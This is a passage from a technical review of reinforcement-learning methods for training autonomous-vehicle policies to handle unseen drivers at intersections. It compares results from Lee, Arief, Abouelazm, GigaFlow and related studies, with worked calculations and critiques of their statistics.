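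The decoder might offer a partial safeguard. It should reconstruct an unfamiliar trajectory poorly, so the ego could ignore the trait estimate and creep forward instead when the reconstruction error is large. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues use the error this way, and this check would miss a driver whose movements look normal until the ego pulls out.

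## Tests with unseen drivers at a T-intersection

Lee and colleagues ran a *cross-evaluation* to test whether this training helps with drivers the ego has not encountered before. They put each of four ego policies into each of six kinds of traffic and measured how often the ego crashed, timed out or completed the turn. In 18 of the 24 pairings, which they call *out-of-distribution* (OOD), the ego had not trained with that kind of traffic.

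In this design, as in the Waymax comparison, egos with different training face the same traffic, so the traffic's difficulty can't explain why one crashes more often than another. In the BehaviorBench results, by contrast, an ego's losses in new traffic could come from either overfitting or harder traffic.

### Four egos and six kinds of traffic

Two of the egos are baselines that trained only in IDM traffic. One uses the method of Ma and colleagues, which labels each driver as conservative or aggressive. The other uses the method of Liu and colleagues, which describes each driver with two learned numbers.

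The remaining two egos trained with IDM drivers half the time and with a meta-policy's drivers the other half. The *guided ego* trained with the meta-policy that had imitated the guiding policies. The *unguided ego* trained with a meta-policy that had the same reward and range of β but no guiding policies to imitate.

The six kinds of traffic are listed below. The percentages follow from drawing β uniformly.

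| Traffic | What controls the social vehicles | β below 0 | β below −1 | Unseen for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | IDM, with conservative and aggressive types | – | – | none |
| Guided | guided meta-policy, β from −1 to 3 | 25% | 0% | both baselines, unguided ego |
| Unguided | unguided meta-policy, β from −1 to 3 | 25% | 0% | both baselines, guided ego |
| A2C | one policy each for β = −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 20% | 0% | all four egos |
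| Wide guided | guided meta-policy, β from −3 to 3 | 50% | 33% | all four egos |
| Wide A2C | one policy for each whole number from −3 to 3 | 43% | 29% | all four egos |

A2C (*advantage actor-critic*) is a reinforcement learning algorithm older than PPO. Like PPO, it uses advantages, but it updates the network only once per batch and doesn't clip the change.

The two wide settings are harder because they contain more obstructive drivers, but they extend the range of β in different ways. In wide guided traffic, the meta-policy receives values of β that it was not trained on, so at β = −3 it might behave much as it does at −1, or erratically. The A2C policies for −2 and −3 were trained with the rewards for those values, which can be higher for hitting the ego than for passing it.

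### Which egos coped

Lee and colleagues rank the results in their discussion but don't state the rates there. The ego of Ma and colleagues had significantly higher collision and timeout rates than the other baseline. It must have been worse at judging when to go, because excessive caution would have increased timeouts but reduced collisions.

Lee and colleagues attribute its failures to having only two labels, which can't capture the variety of drivers. That may be true in learned traffic, but IDM traffic contains exactly two types of driver, and Liu and colleagues' ego vehicle did better there too. This result fits better with Liu and colleagues' earlier objection that a policy trained with true labels has no practice with wrong ones.

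Liu and colleagues' ego did well among IDM drivers but had a high collision rate among learned ones. The guided ego did well in both kinds of traffic it had trained with and also handled unseen drivers better. The unguided ego did well with the drivers it had trained with but poorly with others.

The guided ego has the same network structure as Liu and colleagues' ego, and both trained on 10 million samples, so the guided ego's advantage doesn't come from a larger network or longer training. Some of that advantage may come from the broader data used to train its trait encoder.

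### A narrow gap in wide A2C traffic

Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with one scenario in wide A2C traffic, the hardest setting for an ego that has to choose which drivers to trust. They ran the scenario once with Liu and colleagues' ego and once with the guided ego.

Liu and colleagues' ego pulls out into a narrow gap between two social vehicles at step 30, three seconds into the episode, and causes a collision. The guided ego waits while the aggressive drivers in the far lane pass. It pulls out only when the next car in each lane has a conservative driver, and completes the turn.

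The baseline's reckless-looking choice fits what the ego learned in training. Gaps in the training traffic were far shorter than a car, so the ego learned to enter even a narrow gap if the driver behind the gap seemed conservative. In A2C traffic, the signs that identified a conservative IDM driver may mean something else.

The scenario doesn't show which part of the system failed. The encoder may have mistaken an aggressive driver for a conservative one, or the policy may have gone ahead despite a correct estimate. The trait estimates for this episode would help to distinguish the two, but Lee and colleagues don't report them.

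Waiting for a conservative driver in both lanes also has a cost, which a rough calculation can show. Suppose that drivers with a β of 1 or more yield, that the ego always recognises them, and that a new pair of cars, one in each lane, reaches the junction every two seconds. In 20 seconds, the ego sees ten pairs:

| | Chance that one driver yields | Chance that both drivers in a pair yield | Chance that no pair out of ten yields |
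|---|---|---|---|
| A2C traffic | 3/5 | 36% | 1% |
| Wide A2C traffic | 3/7 | 18% | 13% |

In ordinary A2C traffic, this patience has almost no downside. In wide A2C traffic, even an ego with perfect judgement would time out in about one episode in eight if it always waited for two yielding drivers. It could avoid some of these timeouts by crossing one lane at a time, as Liu and colleagues' ego did in the successful episode they illustrate, but it would then have to stop between two streams of traffic.

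A single scenario also can't show how often each ego behaves this way. Both runs start from the same situation, but the social vehicles react to the ego, so the runs diverge once the egos act differently.

### Why unguided traffic was not enough

The unguided ego is the most informative comparison in the experiment. It had the same proportion of IDM traffic as the guided ego and met drivers with the same range of β, yet it did poorly with unseen drivers. This shows that training with learned drivers that have different values of β is not enough by itself.

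Drivers in unguided traffic had varied β values, but, as Lee and colleagues had found, they did not consistently drive according to those values. A driver with β = −1, which should have kept going, might therefore have made room for the ego.

This could mislead the ego. Liu and colleagues give a reward of 2.5 for completing the turn and −2 for a collision, so pulling out in front of a driver who yields with probability $p$ earns $2.5p - 2(1-p)$ on average, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 44%. If the "aggressive" drivers in unguided traffic yield 60% of the time, pulling out earns 0.7 on average, which is better than waiting until time runs out. But if A2C drivers who look much the same yield only 10% of the time, pulling out earns −1.55 on average.

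The unguided ego had met drivers who never yield, because half of its training traffic was IDM. But it could learn to wait for cars that moved like aggressive IDM cars without learning to be careful around aggressive drivers who moved differently.

This explanation fits the results, but Lee and colleagues did not test it directly. They could have measured how often drivers at each β yield in guided and unguided traffic, then checked whether the unguided ego's collisions mostly involve low-β drivers. Unguided training may also have made the social drivers behave oddly in other ways that the ego adapted to.

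The choice of test traffic also favours the guided ego. Wide guided traffic is classed as unseen for every ego, but it comes from the same network that the guided ego trained with, and two thirds of its drivers have a β between −1 and 3. Most of these drivers are therefore familiar to the guided ego, while the unguided ego has never encountered any of them.

The A2C settings are fairer because no ego trained with A2C drivers, but the guided ego still has an advantage. Each A2C policy specialises in one value of β, as each guiding policy does, and ordinary A2C traffic uses the same five values as the guiding policies. The guided meta-policy had learned to imitate such specialists, so its drivers probably resemble A2C drivers more closely than unguided drivers do. This is a real benefit of guidance if the specialists resemble the drivers an ego will eventually meet, but the experiment doesn't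 establish that they do.

### How different the unseen drivers are

Lee and colleagues count a pairing of an ego policy with a social policy as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the ego's training did not include that social policy. This definition covers anything from a slightly different network to a completely different kind of driver.

Ma and colleagues had already tried smaller changes at the same junction. They trained with equal numbers of conservative and aggressive drivers, then tested with other proportions. They also changed the width of the range from which each driver's gap is drawn, while keeping its average the same. In training, each type's range spans 0.3 times the original gap, and two thirds of it overlaps the other type's range. If the ranges spanned 0.5 times that gap, four fifths would overlap, making the types harder to tell apart.

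Ma and colleagues' method kept its lead over the alternatives in these tests, and the lead grew as more drivers became aggressive. However, the researchers reported each success rate relative to the average of all methods in the same setting. A method can therefore look more robust on this measure while its own success rate falls, if the other methods' rates fall further.

Lee and colleagues' tests go further because they replace the policy behind the social vehicles. But the A2C drivers in the ordinary range have the same reward as the guided ones. If both algorithms found the single best way to drive at β = 1, the two drivers would behave identically and the A2C driver would not be new to the ego. They probably differ, because training rarely finds the best policy exactly and several ways of driving can earn similar rewards. A2C traffic therefore mainly tests whether the ego depends on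 incidental habits of the drivers it trained with.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* tests for the same weakness using independently trained policies, but it also includes tests with replayed human drivers. Lee and colleagues didn't test with replayed human drivers, so their results don't show how the guided ego would cope with human drivers who haven't noticed it.

The drivers with a β below −1 have a new reward, but their movements may still be familiar. Every learned driver follows a straight path and chooses among the same three target speeds, so a driver trying to hit the ego can't swerve towards it or chase it down the side road. If it keeps going at 3 m/s when the ego pulls out, it moves much like an aggressive IDM driver, which every ego has encountered.

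In principle, these drivers could be more deceptive, slowing to 0.5 m/s as if to yield and then accelerating once the ego enters their lane. A driver with β = 1 has no reason to do this, but one with β = −3 may gain from the resulting crash. Inferring such a driver's trait would be much harder, because its early movements would be deliberately misleading. Lee and colleagues do not report whether any of their A2C policies learned to do this.

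The comparison with the baselines is also less even than it appears. For the baselines, the move from IDM to learned traffic is a change from a hand-written formula to drivers that maximise a reward. The guided ego had trained with both kinds, so the unseen drivers it met were always of a familiar kind, maximising a reward of the same form as in training. Its results show that it coped with variations within that kind. To show that it could cope with a change as large as the baselines faced, Lee and colleagues would have had to train it without IDM and then test it in IDM traffic.

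The benchmark of Distelzweig and colleagues covers a wider range of families, and success with one family may not carry over to another. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes policies with randomised rewards that drove in varied styles and negotiated intersections without collisions. But they performed worse than Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, on the CARLA and Waymax benchmarks, probably in part because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

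### Repeated runs and human drivers

Lee and colleagues do not report how many test episodes they ran, how many times they trained each ego, or any confidence intervals. If they ran 500 episodes, as Liu and colleagues did, a measured collision rate of 20% for one trained policy would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. With 100 episodes, the margin would be about 8 points.

More episodes would not show whether retraining the ego would give a similar policy. To check this, Ma and colleagues trained each version of their system three times with different random seeds. For the guided ego, a full check would repeat all four steps, from the first ego to the last. Chance also affects the guiding policies and the meta-policy, so if only the final step were repeated, the results could be consistent only because they all relied on the same unusually good meta-policy.

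Arief and colleagues, who later built on the method, repeated each configuration ten times and published standard deviations. These appear to measure the spread between individual episodes, which is little help in judging how much training runs differ. For a success rate of 75%, the published standard deviation is 44 percentage points, almost the same as the 43 points expected from episodes that either succeed or fail (√(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43).

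Simulated drivers controlled all the social vehicles in Lee and colleagues' tests, and the team did not compare these drivers with recordings of real traffic. They leave real-world datasets to future work. Arief and colleagues did part of this work by estimating β from recorded traffic at German T-intersections. In simulations with drivers based on those estimates, an ego trained with β drawn uniformly from −1 to 3 crashed in 23% of episodes.

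## Choosing how often each driving style appears in training

Lee and colleagues draw β uniformly from −1 to 3, so every driving style in that range is equally common in training. Real traffic is unlikely to have this mix. Suppose β at some junction is normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Only 0.13% of drivers there would have a negative β, compared with 25% in training. The ego would meet such drivers about 185 times as often in training as at the junction, and would get less practice with ordinary ones.

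Drawing β from the natural distribution makes dangerous drivers rare instead. One vehicle in 740 would have a negative β, and only about one in 1.3 million would have a β below −0.9. The ego could finish training without learning anything about the most obstructive drivers.

Arief and colleagues extended the guided method to deal with both problems. They keep the idea of a guided meta-policy and change how often each β appears, in a loop with four steps:

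1. Estimate β for each driver in recordings of real traffic, which gives the natural distribution.
2. Search for the β values at which the current ego fails most often.
3. Add these values to the training mixture.
4. Train the ego on the mixture, weighting each driver by how common it is in natural traffic, and return to step 2.

### Estimating β from recorded traffic

The recordings come from inD, a dataset of German intersections filmed by drones. Arief and colleagues used two T-intersections in Aachen, at Heckstrasse and Neuköllner Strasse. They estimated each vehicle's β by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain the vehicle's behaviour.

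Their version follows Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who applied it to highway driving. It assumes that a driver's probability of choosing a trajectory τ is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(\tau \mid \beta) = \frac{e^{R_\beta(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\beta(\tau')}}$$

The sum runs over the trajectories the driver could have chosen. The estimate is the β that makes the recorded trajectory most probable.

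In the earlier worked example, passing earns a driver 1.0 + 0.2β and yielding earns 0.7 + 0.8β. If these are the only options, a driver yields with probability 29% at β = −1, 57% at β = 1 and 82% at β = 3. Seeing a driver yield once is weak evidence about β, because yielding is only 1.4 times as likely at β = 3 as at β = 1. The probability keeps rising with β, so the best estimate from a single yield would be the highest value allowed. A useful estimate has to come from details of the trajectory, such as how early the driver braked.

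Huang, Wu and Lv used highway trajectories lasting 50 to 70 seconds. They divided each one into 50 five-second pieces, learned the driver's reward from 35 and tested it on the other 15. A car usually passes through a junction in much less time, and only once, so there is less data for learning its driver's reward.

Heckstrasse had lower β values than Neuköllner Strasse, meaning more aggressive drivers. Arief and colleagues suggest that the shape of the Heckstrasse junction lets cars turn faster. If so, β depends partly on the junction, and the same driver could have a different value at each one. The best-fitting normal distribution for Neuköllner Strasse was N(1.8, 0.192²), under which fewer than one driver in 1,000 has a β below 1.2.

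Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, estimated a similar preference from recorded left turns across oncoming traffic. They found that it differed between drivers turning left and drivers going straight, and that people sometimes act competitively in order to coordinate. For example, a driver might speed up early to make it clear who is going first, which can help both cars. An estimator could misclassify this as hostility and assign a low β.

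Arief and colleagues also differ from Lee and colleagues in how they describe the part of the reward that β multiplies. A lower β means a more aggressive driver in both papers, but the scales may not match, so a driver with a β of 1.8 in Aachen may not give up as much as one with the same β in the original method.

### Searching for the drivers that cause failures

The search uses the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly shifts a probability distribution towards the outcomes of interest. It draws β values from the current distribution, tests the ego against drivers with those values, and fits a new distribution to the cases in which the ego failed. In its standard form, the new mean is

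$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i F_i \beta_i}{\sum_i w_i F_i},$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if the ego failed in test $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ corrects for how much more or less often the search drew that β than natural traffic would.

Suppose the first ten draws from N(1.5, 0.5²) are 0.4, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5, and the ego fails with the drivers at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3. These draws come from the natural distribution, so all the weights are 1 and the new mean is 0.83. The next round would contain many more drivers like the three it failed with. A real search would use far more than ten draws, since three failures could easily be due to chance.

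Because failures depend on the ego, the search has to run again after each round of training. The search adjusts only one number per driver, β, so it is much simpler than training other agents to look for the ego's weaknesses. But it can't find a weakness that depends on something other than β, such as an unusual arrangement of cars.

### Weighting drivers by their natural frequency

If training simply used the new distribution, the ego would prepare for a world full of difficult drivers. *Importance sampling* corrects this by multiplying each result by

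$$w(\beta) = \frac{p(\beta)}{q(\beta)},$$

where $p$ is the natural density of β and $q$ is its density in training. The weighted average over training traffic then equals, in expectation, the plain average over natural traffic.

One of Arief and colleagues' experiments uses an invented natural distribution, N(1.5, 0.5²), and a more aggressive training distribution, N(0.5, 0.5²). The ratio simplifies to $e^{4(\beta - 1)}$:

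| β | Natural density | Training density | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 7.4 |

Drivers at 0.5 are seven times as common in training as in natural traffic, so each encounter with one gets a weight of about one seventh. Encounters with drivers at 1.5 are rare in training and get more weight.

With exact weights, the ego's goal is the same as if it had trained in natural traffic. Extra practice gives it better information about rare drivers without increasing their influence on that goal. In the earlier example of a bold and a cautious policy, the bold one had the higher average unless more than 12% of episodes involved a hostile driver. If hostile drivers make up 0.13% of natural traffic, weighted training would still favour the bold policy, however often the ego had practised with them. A designer who wants more protection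 has to change the goal, for instance by penalising collisions more heavily.

Large weights also waste data. By the usual formula for effective sample size, averaging 10,000 episodes with the weights above is about as precise as averaging 183 episodes of natural traffic. If several cars in a scene each draw their own β, their weights multiply and the effective sample size falls further.

Mixing the two distributions limits how large the weights can get. If half of the training drivers came from N(1.5, 0.5²) and half from N(0.5, 0.5²), the three weights would be 0.24, 1 and 1.8, and no weight could exceed 2. Arief and colleagues use a mixture of normal distributions after the first round.

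### Results in Aachen and at roundabouts

Arief and colleagues tested the egos in simulated traffic with β values based on the recordings. "Uniform" is the guided method of Lee and colleagues, and "uniform, weighted" uses the same range of β with importance weights:

| Training distribution | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −1 to 3 | 75.7% | 23.5% | 0.8% |
| Uniform, weighted | 85.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
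| Natural | 81.6% | 8.1% | 10.3% |
| Loop, iteration 1 | 83.4% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Loop, iteration 2 | 89.3% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| Loop, iteration 3 | 93.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Weighting the driving styles, without searching for difficult drivers, nearly halved collisions compared with the uniform ego. Natural sampling reduced collisions further, but in a tenth of episodes its ego was still waiting when time ran out.

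Arief and colleagues argue that the original guided method is too sensitive to extreme cases and therefore performs worse in common ones. The uniform ego pulled out too readily. An overly cautious ego should have timed out often, but this one almost never did. It may have taken risky gaps because waiting achieves little when many drivers are obstructive.

The loop's final result is the best in the table, but the comparison favours it because it trained over three iterations, while the uniform and natural egos trained once. More training might have improved those egos as well. After one iteration, the loop succeeded only 1.8 percentage points more often than natural sampling and crashed more often. The starting data also differed. The natural ego used β estimates from Heckstrasse, while the loop began with a normal distribution based on Neuköllner Strasse.

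The published ± values appear to measure the spread between single episodes rather than between training runs, so they don't show how much of the loop's gain is due to chance.

Arief and colleagues also applied the method to roundabouts, with natural traffic based on the German dataset rounD. They project success rates of 98% for the intersection and 94% for the roundabout at iteration ten. The intersection results in the table are measured and stop at iteration three.

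### Training with harder drivers than the ego will meet

The experiment with invented natural traffic gives a clearer view of how the training mix affects the ego. Arief and colleagues trained egos on normal distributions with different means. The results for a standard deviation of 0.5 were:

| Mean β in training | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 76.1% | 3.7% | 20.2% |
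| 0.5 | 81.1% | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| 1.5 (natural) | 68.1% | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| 2.5 | 70.1% | 21.8% | 3.1% |

The ego vehicle crashed more often when it had trained with more cooperative traffic. Its success rate was highest after training with drivers somewhat more aggressive than the natural ones. Training with the most aggressive drivers led to the fewest crashes, but the ego often failed to complete the turn. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the junction.

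These figures are also noisy. Widening the natural training distribution from a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.75 raised success from 68.1% to 76.5%, a surprisingly large gain for such a small change. Averaged over the four distribution means, success was 74% at a standard deviation of 0.5, 78% at 0.75 and 69% at 1, which only partly supports Arief and colleagues' conclusion that concentrated training distributions tend to do better.

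In the same experiment, uniform sampling with weights succeeded in 88.1% of episodes, compared with 81.1% for the cross-entropy method. The published outcome rates for the weighted ego add up to 109%, so at least one of them is wrong. If the success and collision rates are correct, the timeout rate should be about 1%, not the published 10%.

### Leaving out impossible encounters

The ego vehicle learns nothing from some failures. Arief and colleagues show one case in which traffic is too dense to cross and another in which a car accelerates so suddenly that the ego vehicle can't avoid it. A search for failures keeps finding such cases, and the researchers suggest excluding them in future work.

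Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, did this for dangerous scenarios based on Waymo recordings. They had a rule-based expert drive through each generated scenario and trained the generator to prefer ones the expert could survive. The share of unsolvable scenarios fell from 3.95% to 0.13%, while the average shortest time to a collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds. "Unsolvable" means that this expert failed, so a better driver might have managed some of these scenarios.

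They then compared ways of choosing scenarios for training. Their own method predicts the current policy's chance of success $\hat p$ in each scenario and samples in proportion to $1 - \hat p$. A scenario with a 20% chance of success therefore appears four times as often as one with an 80% chance. An impossible scenario would get the highest weight of all, which is why removing them matters. The crash rates below are averages over several training runs, with standard deviations:

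| How training scenarios are chosen | Normal traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.8% ± 2.6 | 33.3% ± 1.3 |
| By a fixed difficulty score | 14.7% ± 2.3 | 35.5% ± 4.4 |
| By past results | 14.9% ± 1.1 | 35.0% ± 1.9 |
| By predicted failure | 11.8% ± 1.8 | 31.4% ± 3.5 |

Only the prediction method beat random choice, and in adversarial traffic its advantage was smaller than the variation between its runs. Mei and colleagues say past results worked poorly because they go out of date, since a policy may already have learned to handle a scenario it failed earlier. Their predictor was correct about 73% of the time, but the policy did fail in 88.5% of the scenarios the predictor rated most likely to end in failure.

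Unlike Arief and colleagues, they do not reweight difficult scenarios to match their natural frequency. The ego vehicle still crashed less in normal traffic, so extra training on difficult scenarios does not necessarily make ordinary driving worse.

### Adjusting difficulty as the ego learns

A *curriculum* changes the training distribution as the policy improves. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) choose intersection scenarios by how far the results exceed the value network's predictions. This measure is low for scenarios that are too easy, because the network already predicts success, and for those that are too hard, because the ego never does better than predicted. The method therefore filters out impossible scenarios without an expert to identify them.

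At intersections the ego vehicle had not seen, this curriculum achieved an 80% success rate in light traffic, compared with 71% for random scenarios and 45% for a fixed set. In the densest traffic, the rates were 56%, 35% and 16%, respectively. The scenarios varied in road layout, number of vehicles, speed and lane position, but not in how considerate the drivers were.

A second study from the same group, *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues, 2025), varied that. It controls the other cars with a network that takes a number λ from 1 (helpful) to −1 (obstructive). Like β, λ sets how much weight the other drivers give the ego's reward, but its effect also depends on their distance from the ego. If distances are in metres, λ = 0.5 is equivalent to β = 1.5 at 5 m and β = 0.16 at 10 m. At λ = −1 and 5 m, the equivalent β is about −15,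 far beyond the point at which a crash becomes a gain for the driver.

The ego moves to a harder level when it succeeds in more than 75% of episodes and to an easier one when it succeeds in fewer than 25%. Training returns to easier levels 30% of the time so that the ego doesn't forget what it learned there. The network controlling the other cars also continues to learn, so unlike the fixed meta-policy of Lee and colleagues, it can adapt as the ego improves.

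Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues compared the result with an ego trained in the rule-based traffic of CARLA, a driving simulator:

| Test traffic | Curriculum ego: success | Curriculum ego: collision | Rule-trained ego: success | Rule-trained ego: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA rules | 72% | 21% | 76% | 3% |
| Helpful (λ = 1) | 65% | 31% | 43% | 38% |
| Selfish (λ = 0) | 45% | 53% | 47% | 53% |
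| Obstructive (λ = −1) | 40% | 58% | 41% | 59% |

In rule-based traffic, the curriculum ego crashed seven times as often as the other ego, although the paper describes it as safer there. It drove faster and never timed out, while the other ego waited too long and timed out in 18% of episodes. Its success rate was clearly higher only among helpful drivers. Even with them, it succeeded in 65% of episodes on unfamiliar intersections, below the 75% it needed in training to move up a level. It may have spent too little time at the harder levels to learn from them.

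### Choosing a schedule by its results

In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train policies on competing mixtures of scenarios and keep the mixtures whose policies drive best afterwards. This is a more direct guide to what a policy should practise than difficulty, predicted failure or natural frequency. The search ran for 12 generations with ten candidates each and took 3 million training steps. The researchers then used the best candidates to derive a fixed schedule that other policies can follow in 300,000 steps.

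The schedule does not simply get harder. It begins with dense traffic and short gaps, then gives the ego more space to practise smooth control. Fast, busy traffic comes next, followed by sparse traffic on difficult roads, and the last two stages have large gaps between vehicles. In five training runs per method, the schedule gave these average results on new scenarios from Waymo and from a second dataset, nuScenes:

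| Training | Waymo: success | Waymo: collision | nuScenes: success | nuScenes: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 79.6% | 18.2% | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| Easy to hard | 81.0% | 15.2% | 66.5% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 16.2% | 66.5% | 20.0% |
| Evolved schedule | 85.4% | 13.2% | 69.2% | 21.9% |

The schedule had the highest success rate on both datasets. But on nuScenes it hardly reduced collisions compared with recorded traffic, and most of its gain came from the ego leaving the road less often. Ye and colleagues searched over features such as traffic density, speed and following distance. A similar search over β could test whether an ego learns best from obstructive drivers early, midway or late in training.

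## Self-play with randomised rewards at large scale

A curriculum or a search for failures must select which drivers the ego practises with. Self-play avoids this choice because every vehicle learns at once, but the copies of the policy then tend to share the same habits. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, addressed this by giving each copy its own reward weights. Their system, GigaFlow, trained one network on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving.

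### Many weights instead of one

Each GigaFlow agent draws its reward weights at random at the start of every episode. The network receives these weights as input, much as Lee and colleagues' meta-policy receives β, and PPO trains it to maximise the resulting reward. Agents can't see each other's weights or destinations. The same network controls cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, so every agent's experience trains a single policy, which can later drive the ego vehicle.

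Ten numbers in the reward vary between agents. The main terms are:

| Event | Reward | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | how close the agent must get, from 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | w, from 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | w, from 0 to 3 |
| Crossing the line at a red light | −w | w, from 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −w per step for each limit exceeded | w, from 0 to 0.1 |
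| Driving against the lane's direction | a penalty that grows with speed | its weight, by a factor of 100 |
| Keeping to a preferred line in the lane | a small bonus | the line, up to 0.5 m either side of the centre |

These ranges produce some very bad drivers. For example, an agent might reach a light that will stay red for ten seconds, with remaining rewards worth 3. With GigaFlow's discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, waiting reduces their value by about 3%, or 0.1. If there is no risk of a crash, the one agent in ten with a red-light weight below 0.1 does better by driving through. The penalty for driving the wrong way for ten seconds at 10 m/s is 0.0025 for one agent and 2.75 for another, so a few agents do it to shorten their route.

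GigaFlow also simulates inattention, which reward weights can't represent. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. They drive normally between these lapses, so other agents can't tell which ones are about to make a mistake. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues leave these agents' experience out of the training data, so the policy learns to cope with the lapses without imitating them.

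The simulator runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 agents. A full training run takes less than ten days on eight graphics processors and covers a trillion steps, 100,000 times as many as Lee and colleagues used for their final ego. At the published cost of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000. Most driving is uneventful and teaches the policy little, so the system discards the steps with an advantage close to zero, which are about 80% of the total. This more than doubles the training speed. The roads all come from eight synthetic maps that the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors, so they are less varied than the drivers.

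### Caring about crashes and caring about the ego

In terms of the preference reward, every GigaFlow agent has β = 0. Its reward weights set the penalties for its own crashes, discomfort and rule-breaking, whereas β sets how much weight a driver gives to what happens to the ego. Both can make a driver yield, but in different situations.

In the earlier worked example, a social vehicle earns 1.0 by passing the junction and 0.7 by yielding. Suppose the ego might pull out anyway, so that passing carries a 10% risk of a collision. At 10 m/s, GigaFlow's collision penalty is w + 1, and passing earns on average

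$$0.9 \times 1.0 - 0.1\,(w + 1) = 0.8 - 0.1w.$$

Yielding is better if w is above 1, as it is for two thirds of GigaFlow's drivers. But if the ego is certain to wait, passing earns the full 1.0 and none of them yields. A driver with β = 1 yields in both cases.

GigaFlow's drivers therefore yield to a vehicle that might hit them, but have no reason to make room for one that is waiting. An ego trained among them could learn that edging forward makes cautious drivers stop, but edging forward is risky when a human driver hasn't noticed the ego. In the terms of Tian and colleagues, GigaFlow produces reckless drivers but no hostile ones. The ego gets no practice with drivers who block it on purpose. No agent gains from a crash either, because even one with w = 0 loses 1 in a collision at 10 m/s.

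The reward weights that changed driving most had little to do with other vehicles. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran 200 random sets of weights through nuPlan scenarios, grouped the resulting trajectories, and looked for the weights that best explained the groups. The top six concerned position and alignment in the lane, comfort, and how close the agent had to get to its goal. The collision weight was not among them, though it might matter more in scenarios with more conflict. Randomising many weights therefore doesn't guarantee much variety in who gives way.

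Lee and colleagues' ego estimates each driver's hidden traits, whereas GigaFlow's network has no memory and doesn't observe other vehicles' acceleration. It can see that a car is slow, but not that it has just slowed down. It therefore has to choose actions that work reasonably well whoever is driving, then react as the situation changes. In one scripted test, it turned left when an oncoming car yielded and waited when the car kept going.

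### Results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained network on three benchmarks without adjusting it to any of them:

| Benchmark | What controls the other vehicles | GigaFlow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | rules that allow lane changes, plus scripted hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan (Val14) | IDM, along the centre of the lane | 93.8 | 92.2 |
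| Waymax | IDM, along recorded paths | 99.2 | 94.3 |

GigaFlow had never trained with IDM cars or CARLA's rule-based cars, so these tests put it among a different family of drivers. Lee and colleagues' guided ego was never tested this way. The CARLA roads were familiar, though, because GigaFlow's training maps are variants of CARLA's.

In Waymax, the policy collided in 0.43% of 44,097 scenarios, compared with 6.50% for Gulino and colleagues' IDM-trained policy. The comparison isn't controlled, since GigaFlow had far more training and its developers fixed a fault in the simulator's IDM cars. Still, the low collision rate shows that a policy can drive safely among IDM cars without having trained with them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 collisions and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, either an IDM car caused a collision that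 the policy's car couldn't avoid, for example by swerving into it, or the scenario began with two road users already overlapping.

They describe the policy as performing well "amidst human drivers", which overstates what they tested. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other vehicles started from recorded positions, and in Waymax they also followed recorded paths, but IDM controlled their acceleration and braking. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the policy would handle human drivers who hesitate, bluff or fail to notice the ego vehicle.

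In a separate test among copies of itself, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. But for this test they set every vehicle's weights for safe driving, removed the random disturbances to vehicle motion, and made vehicles appear slightly larger to one another. Cautious copies are probably the easiest traffic the policy could meet. BehaviorBench's self-play policy was also much safer among its own copies than among IDM cars.

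### A policy trained on the streets of Tartu

A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia built a similar system in 2026, aiming to eventually run it on a real car in the city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes two networks, each trained by self-play with random reward weights on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. One network, Deep Sets, combines information about surrounding objects in much the same way as GigaFlow's network and adds a memory. The other, a Transformer, uses attention to relate the objects to one another.

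Both did much worse than GigaFlow on CARLA. The driving score depends on how much of each route the ego completes, with deductions for every infraction. Collisions and red-light violations are per kilometre:

| | Test routes | LAV | Longest6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score: Deep Sets | 30 | 27 | 18 |
| Driving score: Transformer | 29 | 17 | 23 |
| Driving score: GigaFlow | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| Vehicle collisions: Transformer | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
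| Vehicle collisions: GigaFlow | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
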